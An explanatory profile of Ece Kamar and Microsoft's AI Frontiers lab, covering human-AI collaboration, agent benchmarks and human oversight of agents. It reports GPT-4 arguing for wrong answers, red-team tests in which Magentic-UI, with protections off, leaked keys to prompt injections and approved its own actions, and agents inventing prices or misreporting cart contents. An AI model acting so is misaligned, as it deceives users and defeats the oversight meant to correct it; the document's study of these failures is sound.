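# Ece Kamar, Microsoft's AI Frontiers lab and the case for AI agents under human control

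## How did Ece Kamar come to lead Microsoft's AI Frontiers lab?

Ece Kamar, a computer scientist born and raised in Turkey, has spent most of her career at Microsoft studying how people and AI systems can work together. By January 2024 she was managing director of AI Frontiers, a new lab within Microsoft Research, the company's research arm. The lab built AI agents and the models behind them, and studied how reliably they worked.

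Those agents run on language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict the next word. A language model on its own takes in and returns only text, so it can draft an email but not send it. An agent can send it because it connects the model to a browser, a database or some other tool. In an interview with WorkLab, Microsoft's publication about work, Kamar described an agent as a loop in which the system perceives its surroundings, decides what to do next, does it, and repeats these steps until the task is complete. This definition is broad enough to cover the phone assistants of a decade ago, which Kamar counted as agents, though isolated and narrow ones.

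Several agents can also share a job in what researchers call a multi-agent system. Kamar's example was a request to find some data, analyse the trends and paste the result into PowerPoint. AutoGen, a Microsoft software framework, splits the request into pieces and gives each to an agent with its own instructions. Another agent, the orchestrator, coordinates the work. Researchers compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that produce a score.

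### From Turkey to Microsoft Research

Kamar nearly didn't study computer science. Students in Turkey sat national exams at the end of high school and picked a university and a subject at the same time. Kamar did not own a computer and thought computer science was for people who really liked games. Halmi's *Role Models in AI*, part of an interview series from the education group AI4ALL, reports that she chose a new university that let students declare a major later, took her first programming class there and enjoyed it because she loved puzzles. A professor who worked on computational linguistics then offered her a summer research project, which was her start in AI.

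Kamar earned her doctorate in computer science at Harvard in 2010 under Barbara Grosz, whom she credits with drawing her towards human-machine collaboration. She joined Microsoft at about that time; in January 2024 she said she had worked there for 13 years. She became a senior researcher in its Adaptive Systems and Interaction group, where she was completely free to choose her topics. She also served on the first study panel of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which publishes periodic assessments of the field. According to her Microsoft Research profile, she holds an adjunct post at Sabancı University in Istanbul and an affiliate post at the University of Washington.

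Kamar bases her case for collaboration on the different strengths of people and AI systems. She told Halmi that AI systems do well when data is plentiful, the task is repetitive and well defined, and the environment holds few surprises. People are inconsistent and biased and do little statistical reasoning, but they have common sense, can imagine how things might have gone otherwise, and adapt to new settings. Kamar concluded that people and machines together would be more effective, efficient and reliable than either alone. However, a pair benefits from complementary strengths only if each case goes to the partner who handles it better, and researchers have since tested how often that happens in human-AI teams.

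Kamar worked on this routing problem in an early paper with Severin Hacker and Eric Horvitz, *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing* (2012). They studied Galaxy Zoo, a citizen-science project in which many volunteers classify the same image of a galaxy. They trained statistical models on the volunteers' past votes and on features that image-analysis software had extracted from the pictures. The models estimated the correct label and predicted how the next volunteer would vote. The system could then weigh the value of one more vote against the effort it required, and stop collecting votes on an image once another was unlikely to change the answer, so that more of the volunteers' effort went to galaxies that were hard to classify.

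That approach depends on the machine being able to estimate, at least roughly, how uncertain it is. Kamar's other line of research studied the cases where it can't, which she calls blind spots. Training data often misrepresents the world, though developers tend to assume it is accurate, and nothing in training reveals the gap. Face recognition fails on dark-skinned people when the training images include too few of them, and speech recognition works less well for children and the elderly. When the errors mostly affect one group of people, the system is biased as well as unreliable.

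Such errors are hard to find because the obvious method, asking people to check the cases where the model is least confident, misses them. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Kamar, Rich Caruana and Eric Horvitz proposed an alternative in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017). They grouped cases by similarity and by the model's confidence, then divided a limited number of human checks among the groups, sampling every group at first and returning more often to those where confident mistakes had turned up. The method works on any predictive model because it needs only the model's outputs. It assumes that mistakes cluster, which is reasonable if they come from a gap in the data but much less so if they are scattered at random.

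### Responsible AI and the GPT-4 tests

Kamar's work on bias and reliability led her into company policy. She became a technical adviser to Aether, which Microsoft describes as its committee on AI, ethics and effects in engineering and research. The company credits her with a large part in building its responsible-AI efforts, though its short biographies do not specify which decisions she influenced. In January 2018 she was the guest on a Microsoft Research podcast about AI and society. According to the episode summary, she argued that putting people in the loop is how to overcome bias and blind spots, and that humans are still "the real deal".

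Five years later, Kamar could try this on a much stronger model. She was by then deputy director of Microsoft Research's Redmond lab, and she and her colleagues had access to OpenAI's GPT-4 in the months before its release in March 2023. She described the experience that April on *AI Frontiers* (2023), a Microsoft Research podcast series that began before the lab of the same name.

GPT-4 impressed her with abilities she had not expected for many years. It could write a poem in Turkish about sunset in Cappadocia, revise its work on request and reason through several steps. But it also hallucinated, stating falsehoods as fact. Kamar traced this to training on internet text without fresh information or a way to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. She and her colleagues called a second, related failure manipulation. The model was poor at recognizing what it did not know, might not admit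 that it lacked an answer, and sometimes tried to convince the user that a wrong answer was right. This makes hallucination worse, because a user who rightly doubts an answer may get an argument for it instead of a correction.

Kamar offered what she called short-term remedies. One was grounding, in which developers put relevant material into the model's input. A search engine can supply its top results, and an email assistant can supply earlier messages to the same person. Developers can also instruct the model to cite a source for every factual statement. Kamar thought the more important benefit of citations was that they let people check the model's statements, which kept "the human in the driver's seat". However, grounding is only as good as the material supplied, and citations help only readers who open the links. For offensive content, Microsoft's teams added separate moderation modules.

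Testing also had to change. Developers of older machine-learning systems measured how often a model was right on data they had held back, but open-ended text generation has no fixed set of correct answers to score against. Kamar's colleagues had GPT-4 simulate conversations based on common queries and then check them for hallucinations, which produced tests at a scale human testers could not match. But a model checking its own output will miss mistakes that come from its own blind spots. Kamar accepted that people needed to monitor the pipeline, and she wanted red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for failures, wherever an error would matter most. Her example was a search engine giving wrong guidance on a critical health query.

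In the same conversation, she defined an agent as a system that is aware, can act and can learn. Her later WorkLab definition leaves out learning. She said the systems available in 2023 did not learn from use. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, did not take a programmer's feedback into account the way a colleague would, so it was not yet an agent under her definition from that year.

### Founding the lab

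Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page dates the lab's founding to October 2023. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who helped to set it up, gives the fullest account of why in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026). He recalls that after ChatGPT's release, the usual way of working at Microsoft Research was clearly inadequate. A researcher pursuing a clever idea alone would finish late and could not build strong enough comparisons to show that the idea was worth adopting. So Langford and several colleagues organised a group that could put more people on fewer projects. It grew to about 50 people, which is small for a lab competing at the frontier, and was often short of computing power.

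Kamar made the public case for the lab on 30 January 2024 in Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024), appearing as managing director beside her colleagues Sébastien Bubeck and Ahmed Awadallah. She wanted the work to form a pyramid rather than separate lines of research that each made their own progress. At the base were general models such as Phi, a family of small language models. Above them were models specialised for particular skills, such as Orca, and then orchestration with tools such as AutoGen. Two further projects applied to every layer. One was to make systems learn from the people who use them, since even the best systems were static. The other was evaluation, which she compared to headlights because a lab moving that fast needed better ways to measure its progress, for whole systems as well as single models.

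Speed was a large part of the plan. Bubeck called planning ten years ahead meaningless. Rafah Hosn, a product manager at the lab, told a Microsoft Research podcast that it was no longer possible to pilot an idea for three months and then take a year to turn it into a product, because other innovations would overtake it. This was partly why Kamar wanted the lab to stay inside Microsoft Research. Microsoft Research's older groups could take on slower and riskier questions that AI Frontiers could not, and the two could share their findings.

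Kamar wanted AI development to be both fast and responsible, and she rejected the idea that people had to choose between stopping AI and going as fast as possible. She proposed openness as the way to have both. If outsiders could examine small models that reasoned well, they could find out why, and could work on the models' biases and toxic output. Awadallah's account of Orca shows how hard it was to do this properly. His team wanted to publish the original model but never did, because it had no settled process for deciding whether a release was safe. The team worked one out with the rest of the company before releasing anything else, and Awadallah said they were still learning what it means to measure safety.

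### Control, safety and the mission

In the panel, Kamar described the lab's mission only as expanding the frontiers of AI capabilities, but other official descriptions include more goals. Her Microsoft Research profile describes the lab as pushing the frontier of "capabilities, efficiency and control". In mid-2026, the lab's job adverts on Microsoft Research's *Career opportunities* page listed "capabilities, efficiency, and safety". They also used the term "Pareto frontier", which economists use for the set of options where improving on one goal means giving up some of another. Expanding that frontier means finding designs that are more capable without being less safe, or safer without being less capable.

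Safety and control are different. An agent that does exactly what its user wants is under control, but it may still harm other people if the user is careless or malicious, so a safe agent will sometimes refuse its user. Kamar has also used "control" in at least two senses. When she talked about specialising models on the panel, she meant getting a model to produce the output its developer wants. In the 2023 podcast, she meant a person deciding what an AI system may do on their behalf and staying accountable for it. Only the second sense is human oversight, and it is unclear from the one-line mission in her profile which she had in mind.

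By spring 2026 the mission on the lab's own page used neither word. Microsoft Research described looking at the world through an "agent-native lens", with people and agents working together free of existing processes. The concern with failure had moved into a list of research areas, under "agentic robustness", meaning consistent, trustworthy performance in real conditions. The versions look like copy that different people wrote for different readers rather than a steady retreat from safety, since the job adverts still used the older wording that June.

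On 14 September 2026, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page announced that the lab had left Microsoft Research to join Microsoft AI, a larger division of the company, and would pursue the same research there. But in Langford's view, the division's leaders believe in making models bigger and are "aggressively not" interested in research, and he left. He wrote in his post that AI Frontiers was over, but as EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) pointed out, he did not specify whether he meant the group he helped to found or the whole lab.

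Kamar's current position is unclear from outside Microsoft. In mid-November, EconoTimes found her listed on the lab's page as corporate vice president and lab director, a step up from managing director, the title Microsoft was still using elsewhere. Langford, however, wrote that every other member of the founding leadership seemed to have reached a conclusion similar to his, though he named nobody. Kamar was part of that leadership, so the remark may well include her, but it does not confirm that she has left.

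## What role does Kamar say people must keep when agents act for them?

Kamar says that people should remain in charge of what agents do for them and that developers should give them the means to do so. Her position has changed little over the years, though her reasons for it have changed more.

The earliest version of Kamar's view is in Halmi's undated interview, from Kamar's time as a senior researcher. The introduction paraphrases her as believing that important tasks were unlikely ever to be fully automated. Kamar's own words in the interview don't go as far. She said that people who aimed only to automate existing work would miss "the true power of human-machine partnership", which is advice about what to build rather than a prediction about what machines will never do.

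In Tech Brew's *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents*, from December 2024, Kamar said that people had to oversee AI systems, understand how they work and correct them, unless the systems reached "almost a perfect performance level". Until then, she said, human control was paramount and agents could not override it. This condition suggests that people could eventually step back from a good enough agent.

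Microsoft's WorkLab interview with Kamar is undated too, but it probably dates from the first half of 2025, because it refers to the company's Analyst agent as new. Kamar compared an agent to a new colleague people have to build trust with. She wanted that trust to be "informed", meaning that she would know enough about the work to believe it was going well, and could step in when it wasn't. She didn't name a level of performance at which people would no longer need this knowledge or the ability to step in.

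*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a paper Kamar co-wrote that July, went further. It argued that human involvement would remain essential even as agents became more capable and reliable. People would still need to preserve their own agency, settle unforeseen ambiguities and help agents adapt to a changing world. A lower error rate does not remove the need for people to preserve their agency. The paper has 20 authors, so although Kamar was willing to put her name to it, the wording may not be hers.

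Kamar spoke at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on 24 January 2026. According to the abstract (AAAI, 2025), the greatest task was "fostering the human wisdom to guide" smarter machines, rather than building them. She had used the same abstract for a talk at Berkeley on 10 December 2025 (Bay Area Science, *Navigating the AI Horizon*, 2025). The abstract is about what society should do with AI, and is too general to establish who should approve an agent's actions.

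So the position did not reverse. Kamar described a point at which people might give up control only in the 2024 interview. She may have changed her mind about that, or she may only have been describing the agents that existed at the time.

### Where a person can step in

Kamar's WorkLab example begins with an agent proposing a plan. It will find some information, write an email and then query a database. The user reads this before the agent has done anything and can respond in several ways:

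- **Join in.** The user asks the agent to call them at the database step so that they can do it together.
- **Redirect.** The user tells the agent to leave that database alone and use another one.
- **Stop.** The user rejects the plan.

To join in, users only need to know which step is delicate, but to redirect the agent they need knowledge it lacks, such as which database is up to date. The order of the steps also matters, because the email comes before the database query, and a user who joins at the query has left the agent to write the email alone. All of this depends on the agent doing what the plan describes, but Mozannar and colleagues found that their agents often did more within a step than its description implied.

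Kamar also told Tech Brew that agents need memory and a way to learn from their users. If a user corrects an agent's choice of database on Monday and the agent proposes the wrong one again on Tuesday, the user has to watch that step every time. If the agent remembers the correction, the user can see it working as expected, and Kamar thinks people develop trust by seeing this.

She said this could only happen through memory and learning, which is too strong, since people trust calculators that remember nothing about them. Her argument works better for jobs where the right result depends on the user's preferences. Memory can also build uninformed trust, because people check less after a run of successes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular AI user said that once a system was doing a good job, "then I become mindless".

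### How Magentic-UI puts this into practice

The lab built Magentic-UI, an open-source prototype, to study how people and agents work together. Its orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, write code and handle files, and it treats the user as another member of the team. Mozannar and colleagues illustrate the system with the example of an employee who wants to book a shuttle to work.

The employee and the orchestrator start by planning together. If the request is unclear, the orchestrator asks a question. It then drafts a list of steps in plain language, which the employee can edit, for example to add the right booking link. No step runs until the employee accepts the plan.

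They share the execution too. The employee can watch the agent's browser, pause the agent and take over to pick a different seat. The orchestrator can also hand a step to the employee, but the designers told it to try the other agents first to interrupt people as little as possible.

People must approve an agent's risky actions. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent must ask the user before uploading a file but can scroll without asking. Clicks can have many different effects, so a language model judges whether to ask.

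Afterwards the employee can save the routine. A language model turns the record of the task, including the employee's messages, into a plan for next time. This provides part of the memory Kamar wanted, since a correction can carry over to the next booking, but it does not store personal preferences more generally.

To measure the value of human help, the researchers had language models play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing, reading files and running code. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of them alone and 42.6% with a stronger model as the user. When the user ran on the same model as the agents but had a human-written plan for each question, Magentic-UI completed 51.9%, or 71% more than it did alone. It asked this better-informed user for help in only 10% of tasks.

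A little good advice evidently helped a lot. But the best-performing simulated user had instructions for solving each question and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so part of the gain was its own work. The researchers call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback because real people can step in at any time. That is true only if real people know as much as the simulated users and pay as much attention. The simulated users gave feedback on plans and helped when asked, so the experiment barely tests whether a person would notice a mistake the agent made confidently.

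Twelve people also tried the system. Many edited the plans to add their own preferences, and several found this easy. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, though some wanted approval for payments. Only 41.7% said they would like to use the system frequently. One participant did not want to watch all the time because that "defeats the whole purpose", and each approval does take up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

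### Can an agent override the person?

Kamar's rule that agents must not override people depends on the safeguards that enforce it. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI in 24 attack scenarios, and none of the attacks succeeded with the default settings. The system asked users before taking risky actions and ran in isolated containers without their passwords.

The researchers then turned the protections off. This time prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, made the system leak private security keys. In another case, the system logged into its own web interface and approved its own actions, which Kamar had ruled out. The model's judgement did not prevent this.

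Microsoft AI, the division that AI Frontiers joined, has since proposed building respect for human control into its models in a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released for public consultation. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the code runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide model development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft would require models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

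Mustafa Suleyman, the division's chief executive, described the code as a constitution of sorts in Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The code comes from his division and should not be read as Kamar's work. It is also stricter than her 2024 statement because, if control ranks above capability, almost perfect performance alone does not justify giving a model freedom.

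### Who decides that an agent is nearly perfect?

Kamar did not tell Tech Brew who would make that decision. A developer could set a passing score on a benchmark, but most benchmarks score each task against one right answer, and users often disagree about what is right.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) encountered this when they studied Magentic-UI in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. Most of them work at Microsoft Research, and Kamar was not an author. They asked participants to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Three participants noticed that ticket prices varied by day. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third the weekend price. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price.

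An average score also doesn't show how serious the errors are. An error rate that is fine for pizza orders may be unacceptable for payments, so the person harmed by a mistake has a good claim to decide what rate is acceptable. In Magentic-UI, though, developers and a language model determine which actions need the user's approval, unless the user turns on approval for every action.

### Do people catch the mistakes?

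People often miss an agent's mistakes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct total. In the pizza task, one participant believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

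A natural remedy is to have the AI explain itself, which Kamar had helped to test years earlier. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, presented at a 2021 conference, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge reviews of beer or books, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, which is consistent with Kamar's case for partnership.

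Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 88% when the words behind the AI's choice were highlighted. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The researchers also tried arguing for the second-best answer when the AI was unsure. People then deferred to the AI less, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate. They still had to spot the cases where the AI was confidently wrong, the blind spots that Kamar had studied before.

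The study also exposes a weakness in the case for partnership. Bansal and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which the AI was much better than the people. In one, people detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87% and the two together with about 75%, so adding a person to the AI made the result worse. If agents keep improving, accuracy alone will justify human involvement in fewer tasks, and Kamar will have to rely more on the argument from human agency.

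Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem with agents. They designed a new display for Magentic-UI that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. With this display, people took about 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73% to 77%, and when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. Only 12 people took part, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The researchers concluded that the standard practice of listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

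Programmers have the same trouble. In October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden faults that came straight after one, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. If that pattern holds outside the laboratory, supervision will get worse as agents approach the near-perfect level in Kamar's condition, because visible failures will be rarer.

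Experienced developers take shortcuts too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 of them, including 12 who worked at Microsoft. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, the same assumption that the faults in the coding experiment exploited. The researchers say the developers chose "efficient, not perfect, oversight".

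### How Kamar could reply

Most of these experiments tested people who were checking finished work, whereas Kamar's example involves the person at the planning stage, when changes are easy to make. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers already work this way, setting limits before they give an agent a task and planning it together. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation goes wrong, also recommends previews of a whole task when the stakes are high or the instructions are vague. But reviewing a plan cannot catch every error. Nobody reviewing the aquarium plan could have known that the agent would fail to find a price and make one up.

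Kamar could also point out that people can keep control without finding every error. A user who denies an agent access to their bank account limits the damage it can do, even if they never read its log. This is the best support for her position because it holds even when the supervisor is careless. It helps less once the user lets the agent pay for things, since they then have to notice when it is about to buy the wrong ticket.

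Imperfect supervision is better than none. The programmers stopped 28 of the 71 pieces of faulty code, all of which would have gone through without them. The danger is that an employer would treat the other 43 as checked.

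## How well did Kamar say agents work, and how has the lab tried to improve them?

Kamar gave her clearest estimate of agents' abilities in the December 2024 interview with Tech Brew. She said the best systems could reliably do about 30% to 35% of the tasks her lab gave them, while a person could do around 85%. She didn't name a benchmark, but the figures closely match those in a report she had co-written the month before.

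In *Magentic-One*, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested a team of agents on three benchmarks. The team scored 38.0% on GAIA, where people had scored 92.0%. It scored 32.8% on WebArena, where agents use working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites, and where people had scored 78.2%. It scored 27.7% on AssistantBench, which includes questions such as which supermarkets within two blocks of a Chicago park sell ready-to-eat salad for under $15.

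Kamar presented her estimate as a measure of the whole field, but it was slightly low for that, because another system, Jace.AI, had already reached 57.1% on WebArena. The estimate was generous in other ways. AssistantBench gives partial credit, and Magentic-One's answers there were exactly right only 13.3% of the time. The word "reliably" also suggests that the agents could do the same task twice, which the three scores don't measure.

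### How far the gap has closed

By mid-2026, agents had caught up with people on both benchmarks that have a human score. GAIA's leaderboard lists a system combining several models that scored 93.36% in June 2026. On WebArena, the agent in *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) scored 80.4% on the 179 tasks that people had also tried, and 75.7% on all 812. The researchers found that the automatic scorer wrongly passed some attempts and wrongly failed others, so three people checked every result. Magentic-One's score came from the automatic scorer alone, but the gap between the two WebArena scores is too large for scoring errors to explain.

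Progress on AssistantBench is harder to judge. The top score on Princeton University's *AssistantBench* leaderboard is 38.81%, but it covers only the 33 public questions, while Magentic-One was tested on the 181 hidden ones. The newest model on the leaderboard is from September 2025, so it shows little about current agents.

Reliability has improved less than these scores suggest. *E-Bench* (2026) ran each task three times and required the agent to make exactly the right changes in a software product. The best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded at least once on 87.6% of tasks but all three times on only 58.8%. The second figure is well below the 85% Kamar gave for people, though people would also score lower if they had to succeed three times in a row.

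### How orchestration works

Magentic-One is the lab's most detailed attempt to handle jobs like Kamar's example of turning data trends into PowerPoint slides. In their paper on the system, Fourney and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks for a slide presentation on recent AI safety papers.

For Kamar's request, the orchestrator would start a "task ledger" listing the facts given in the request, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. It would then read a description of each agent and write a plan. WebSurfer, which operates a browser, would find and download the data. FileSurfer would open the files. Coder would write one program to calculate the trends and another to make the slides, and ComputerTerminal would run them.

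Before each step, the orchestrator checks whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself and whether it is making progress. It also chooses which agent should act next and what instruction to give it. A counter goes up if, for example, WebSurfer keeps trying a dead download link. Once the count passes two, the orchestrator works out what went wrong, updates the ledger and writes a new plan, and the other agents start afresh. The orchestrator stops when it judges the job complete. If it reaches a limit on time or attempts first, it gives its best guess.

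The agents don't have to follow the plan exactly, which lets them adapt but makes the plan a poor basis for a person's approval. Magentic-UI later added more chances for people to step in.

Fourney and colleagues tested how much the orchestrator contributed by replacing it with a simpler one that only chose which agent acted next. Performance on GAIA's public questions fell by 31%. Removing any of the specialised agents reduced it by between 21% and 39%, although the remaining agents sometimes compensated. Without Coder and ComputerTerminal, for instance, FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output. The full system compared less well with other systems on easy tasks than on hard ones, perhaps because coordination adds chances for error on short tasks.

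### What became of AutoGen

Magentic-One runs on AutoGen, which Kamar described to WorkLab as something "we created". But the paper that introduced it, *AutoGen* (2023), came out two months before her lab was founded and lists Kamar among dozens of people who gave feedback. AG2, a project that continues AutoGen's development outside Microsoft, credits AutoGen to Qingyun Wu of Penn State, Chi Wang of Microsoft Research and collaborators. Kamar had a more direct role in Magentic-One, as one of its four program leads.

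AG2 began in late 2024, when some of AutoGen's creators started their own version. Microsoft kept developing the original for about another year, then combined it with Semantic Kernel, another of its toolkits, to make Microsoft Agent Framework. VentureBeat reported that AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches but no new features. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 of the new framework that April as a supported product. It included the orchestration method from the lab's Magentic-One, with optional pauses for human approval.

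### Why Eureka reports more than one score

An overall score of 35% doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. If most of the failures involve reading charts, a developer can give the charts to a person or another model, but if the failures are random, somebody has to check all of the agent's work.

The lab's Eureka project looked for such patterns in the models that agents run on. In *Eureka*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models and reported separate results for abilities such as following instructions, finding information and understanding images. Several models already scored above 85% on popular benchmarks, which made them hard to tell apart, so the researchers chose tests on which at least roughly half the models scored below 80%. They also broke the results down by type of question.

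The researchers found no single best model. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o at recognising objects, but trailed both by at least 15% on questions about images. Most models did worse when a problem was given as a picture instead of text. The models were also weak at finding information that met several conditions. Less than 55% of what they returned met the conditions, and their answers were less than 25% complete.

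Eureka also measured consistency. Across three identical runs, Gemini 1.5 Pro's results disagreed on 26% of a sample of image questions. In several cases, across the GPT, Claude and Llama families, a new version failed more than 10% of the examples that the old one had got right. So a user who has learned which steps to leave to an agent may have to learn again after an update, even if the new model is better on average. The models Eureka tested are now old, but *E-Bench*'s repeated runs show that inconsistency remains a problem.

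### Small models with narrow jobs

Kamar told Tech Brew that her lab saw the model as only one component of a system. Magentic-One's results support this, since its score fell sharply when the researchers simplified the orchestrator and kept the same model. But the model matters too, since the GAIA score rose from 32.3% to 38.0% when they used OpenAI's o1-preview instead of GPT-4o for planning and coding.

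Her argument for small models depends on dividing the work among agents. An agent that only uses the web needs different abilities from one that helps doctors with medical questions. If one model runs every agent, it needs all of their abilities and must be very large. If each agent has its own model, a developer can train a small one with just the abilities its job requires.

Phi, Microsoft's best-known family of small models, began with the Machine Learning Foundations team in the company's research arm. That team released the first Phi model in June 2023, before AI Frontiers existed. Phi models are also general-purpose, so they show what small models can do but not the benefit of giving one a single job.

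Fara-7B, a small computer-use model the lab released in November 2025, is a closer test of Kamar's claim. It has seven billion parameters, the adjustable values in a model. To produce training data, the lab used a multi-agent system based on Magentic-One and Magentic-UI to carry out tasks on live websites, at about $1 per checked example. The lab then trained Fara-7B to imitate the successful attempts. At each step, the model processes screenshots, writes a short piece of reasoning and takes one action, such as a click.

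In May 2026, the lab released a second generation, Fara1.5, in three sizes. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes added training on six simulated services, including email and a calendar, where an agent could practise sending messages without real consequences. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on popular websites, WebVoyager is another test on live sites, and WebTailBench is the lab's own collection of less common tasks.

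| Model | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager | WebTailBench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 34.1 | 73.5 | 24.1 |
| Fara1.5-4B | 57.3 | 80.8 | 27.4 |
| Fara1.5-9B | 63.4 | 86.6 | 32.3 |
| Fara1.5-27B | 72.3 | 89.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.4 agent that produced the training examples | 83.4 | 93.4 | 57.4 |

The new 4B model beat the old 7B one on all three tests, so better training mattered more than size here. Scores depend heavily on the test, though. The 9B model completed 87% of the WebVoyager tasks but only 32% of the lab's own. The release announcement, Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, reports that the 27B model scored more than 90% on Online-Mind2Web, but the paper's 72.3% is the better figure to use because it averages three runs under a described method.

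The two other May releases were MagenticBrain, an orchestrator model with 14 billion parameters, and MagenticLite, the application that connects it to Fara and the user's files. In their talk *MagenticLite*, Behl, Shi and Mozannar gave the example of a user who wants to book a dentist appointment and add it to a calendar. MagenticBrain works out the steps, writes code if necessary and hands the browser work to Fara. They said MagenticBrain competes with much larger models, but neither their talk nor the announcement gives a score for it.

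### When Fara asks for approval

Fara-7B always stopped before an irreversible step such as a payment, so users had to finish the job themselves. Fara1.5 can finish it but has to get permission first.

To teach the agent when to ask, Awadallah and colleagues sorted training tasks by whether the user had authorised the irreversible step, given all the details of the task and supplied the necessary personal information. If someone just asks for a flight, the agent should request the missing details, fill in the form and check with the user before submitting it. If the user gives all the details and says "submit it", the agent goes ahead without pausing. The researchers discarded training examples in which an agent should have stopped for approval but carried on without it.

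The benchmark scores don't show how well this works because no user was present in the tests. Whenever Fara1.5 asked a question, the software sent a standard reply telling it to continue without making things up or taking an irreversible step. The researchers say that people in internal studies found the new version smoother and easier to control.

MagenticLite also plans one step at a time, whereas Magentic-UI showed the user a whole plan before starting. Planning step by step helps a small model recover from mistakes, but it gives the user less to review at the start, so more depends on the agent recognising a critical step when it reaches one.

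### Did larger models overtake them?

The lab's own work provides some of the best evidence that they did. For Fara1.5, the lab replaced the multi-agent system that had produced the training examples with a single agent running on GPT-5.4, and success on Online-Mind2Web rose from 67% to 83%. The underlying model changed at the same time, so this doesn't show that one agent is better than several. But one of the researchers' reasons for the switch was that they could now benefit from each new model without redesigning the orchestration.

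General models also lead on newer tests. In *WebArena-Pro*, published in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each completed 62.3% of tasks when running inside coding agents. Two Qwen models in a simpler set-up completed 5.0% and 15.7%. However, Gemma4 31B, small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer, scored 30.3% in that simpler set-up, the same as Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the leaders' advantage may therefore come from the software around the model, which is Kamar's point about components.

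The lab mainly replies that small models cost less and can run on the user's own hardware. Microsoft Research promises "a fraction of the cost" but gives no price comparison. The saving has to outweigh the time people spend fixing failures, and Fara1.5-9B failed 37% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 17% for the GPT-5.4 agent. A small model makes most sense for frequent jobs where a failure is obvious and easy to repair.

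Privacy is a stronger argument, because a company that can't send its records to an outside provider can't use that provider's hosted model, however good it is. MagenticLite can keep the files and the model on the same machine. But users can also connect it to a model hosted elsewhere, and any website the agent visits still receives whatever the agent types there.

Developers can also combine small and large models. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, lists an NVIDIA system at 90.37% on GAIA. Its orchestrator has only eight billion parameters and sends work to specialised tools and larger models. This result supports the lab's bet that a small model can coordinate the work, but it doesn't show that small models can do all of it.

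### How Kamar's forecasts turned out

Kamar was right that progress would not slow. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. She had expected developers to combine larger models with other methods, such as giving models more time to reason, but said she had no data on whether scale alone would bring diminishing returns.

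She also expected many more specialised models. Fara, MagenticBrain and NVIDIA's orchestrator fit that forecast. She never said such models would beat the largest general ones.

Kamar's forecast that multi-agent methods would last has also held up, though not for every purpose. She already knew in 2024 that o1 could do some of an orchestrator's reasoning by itself, but she thought multi-agent systems would survive because organisations were creating lasting agents to represent different kinds of expertise, and those agents would still need coordination. Microsoft's new framework supports that use. Fourney and colleagues went further and called the approach "poised to become the leading paradigm". That looks less certain now that the lab has switched to a single agent for producing training data.

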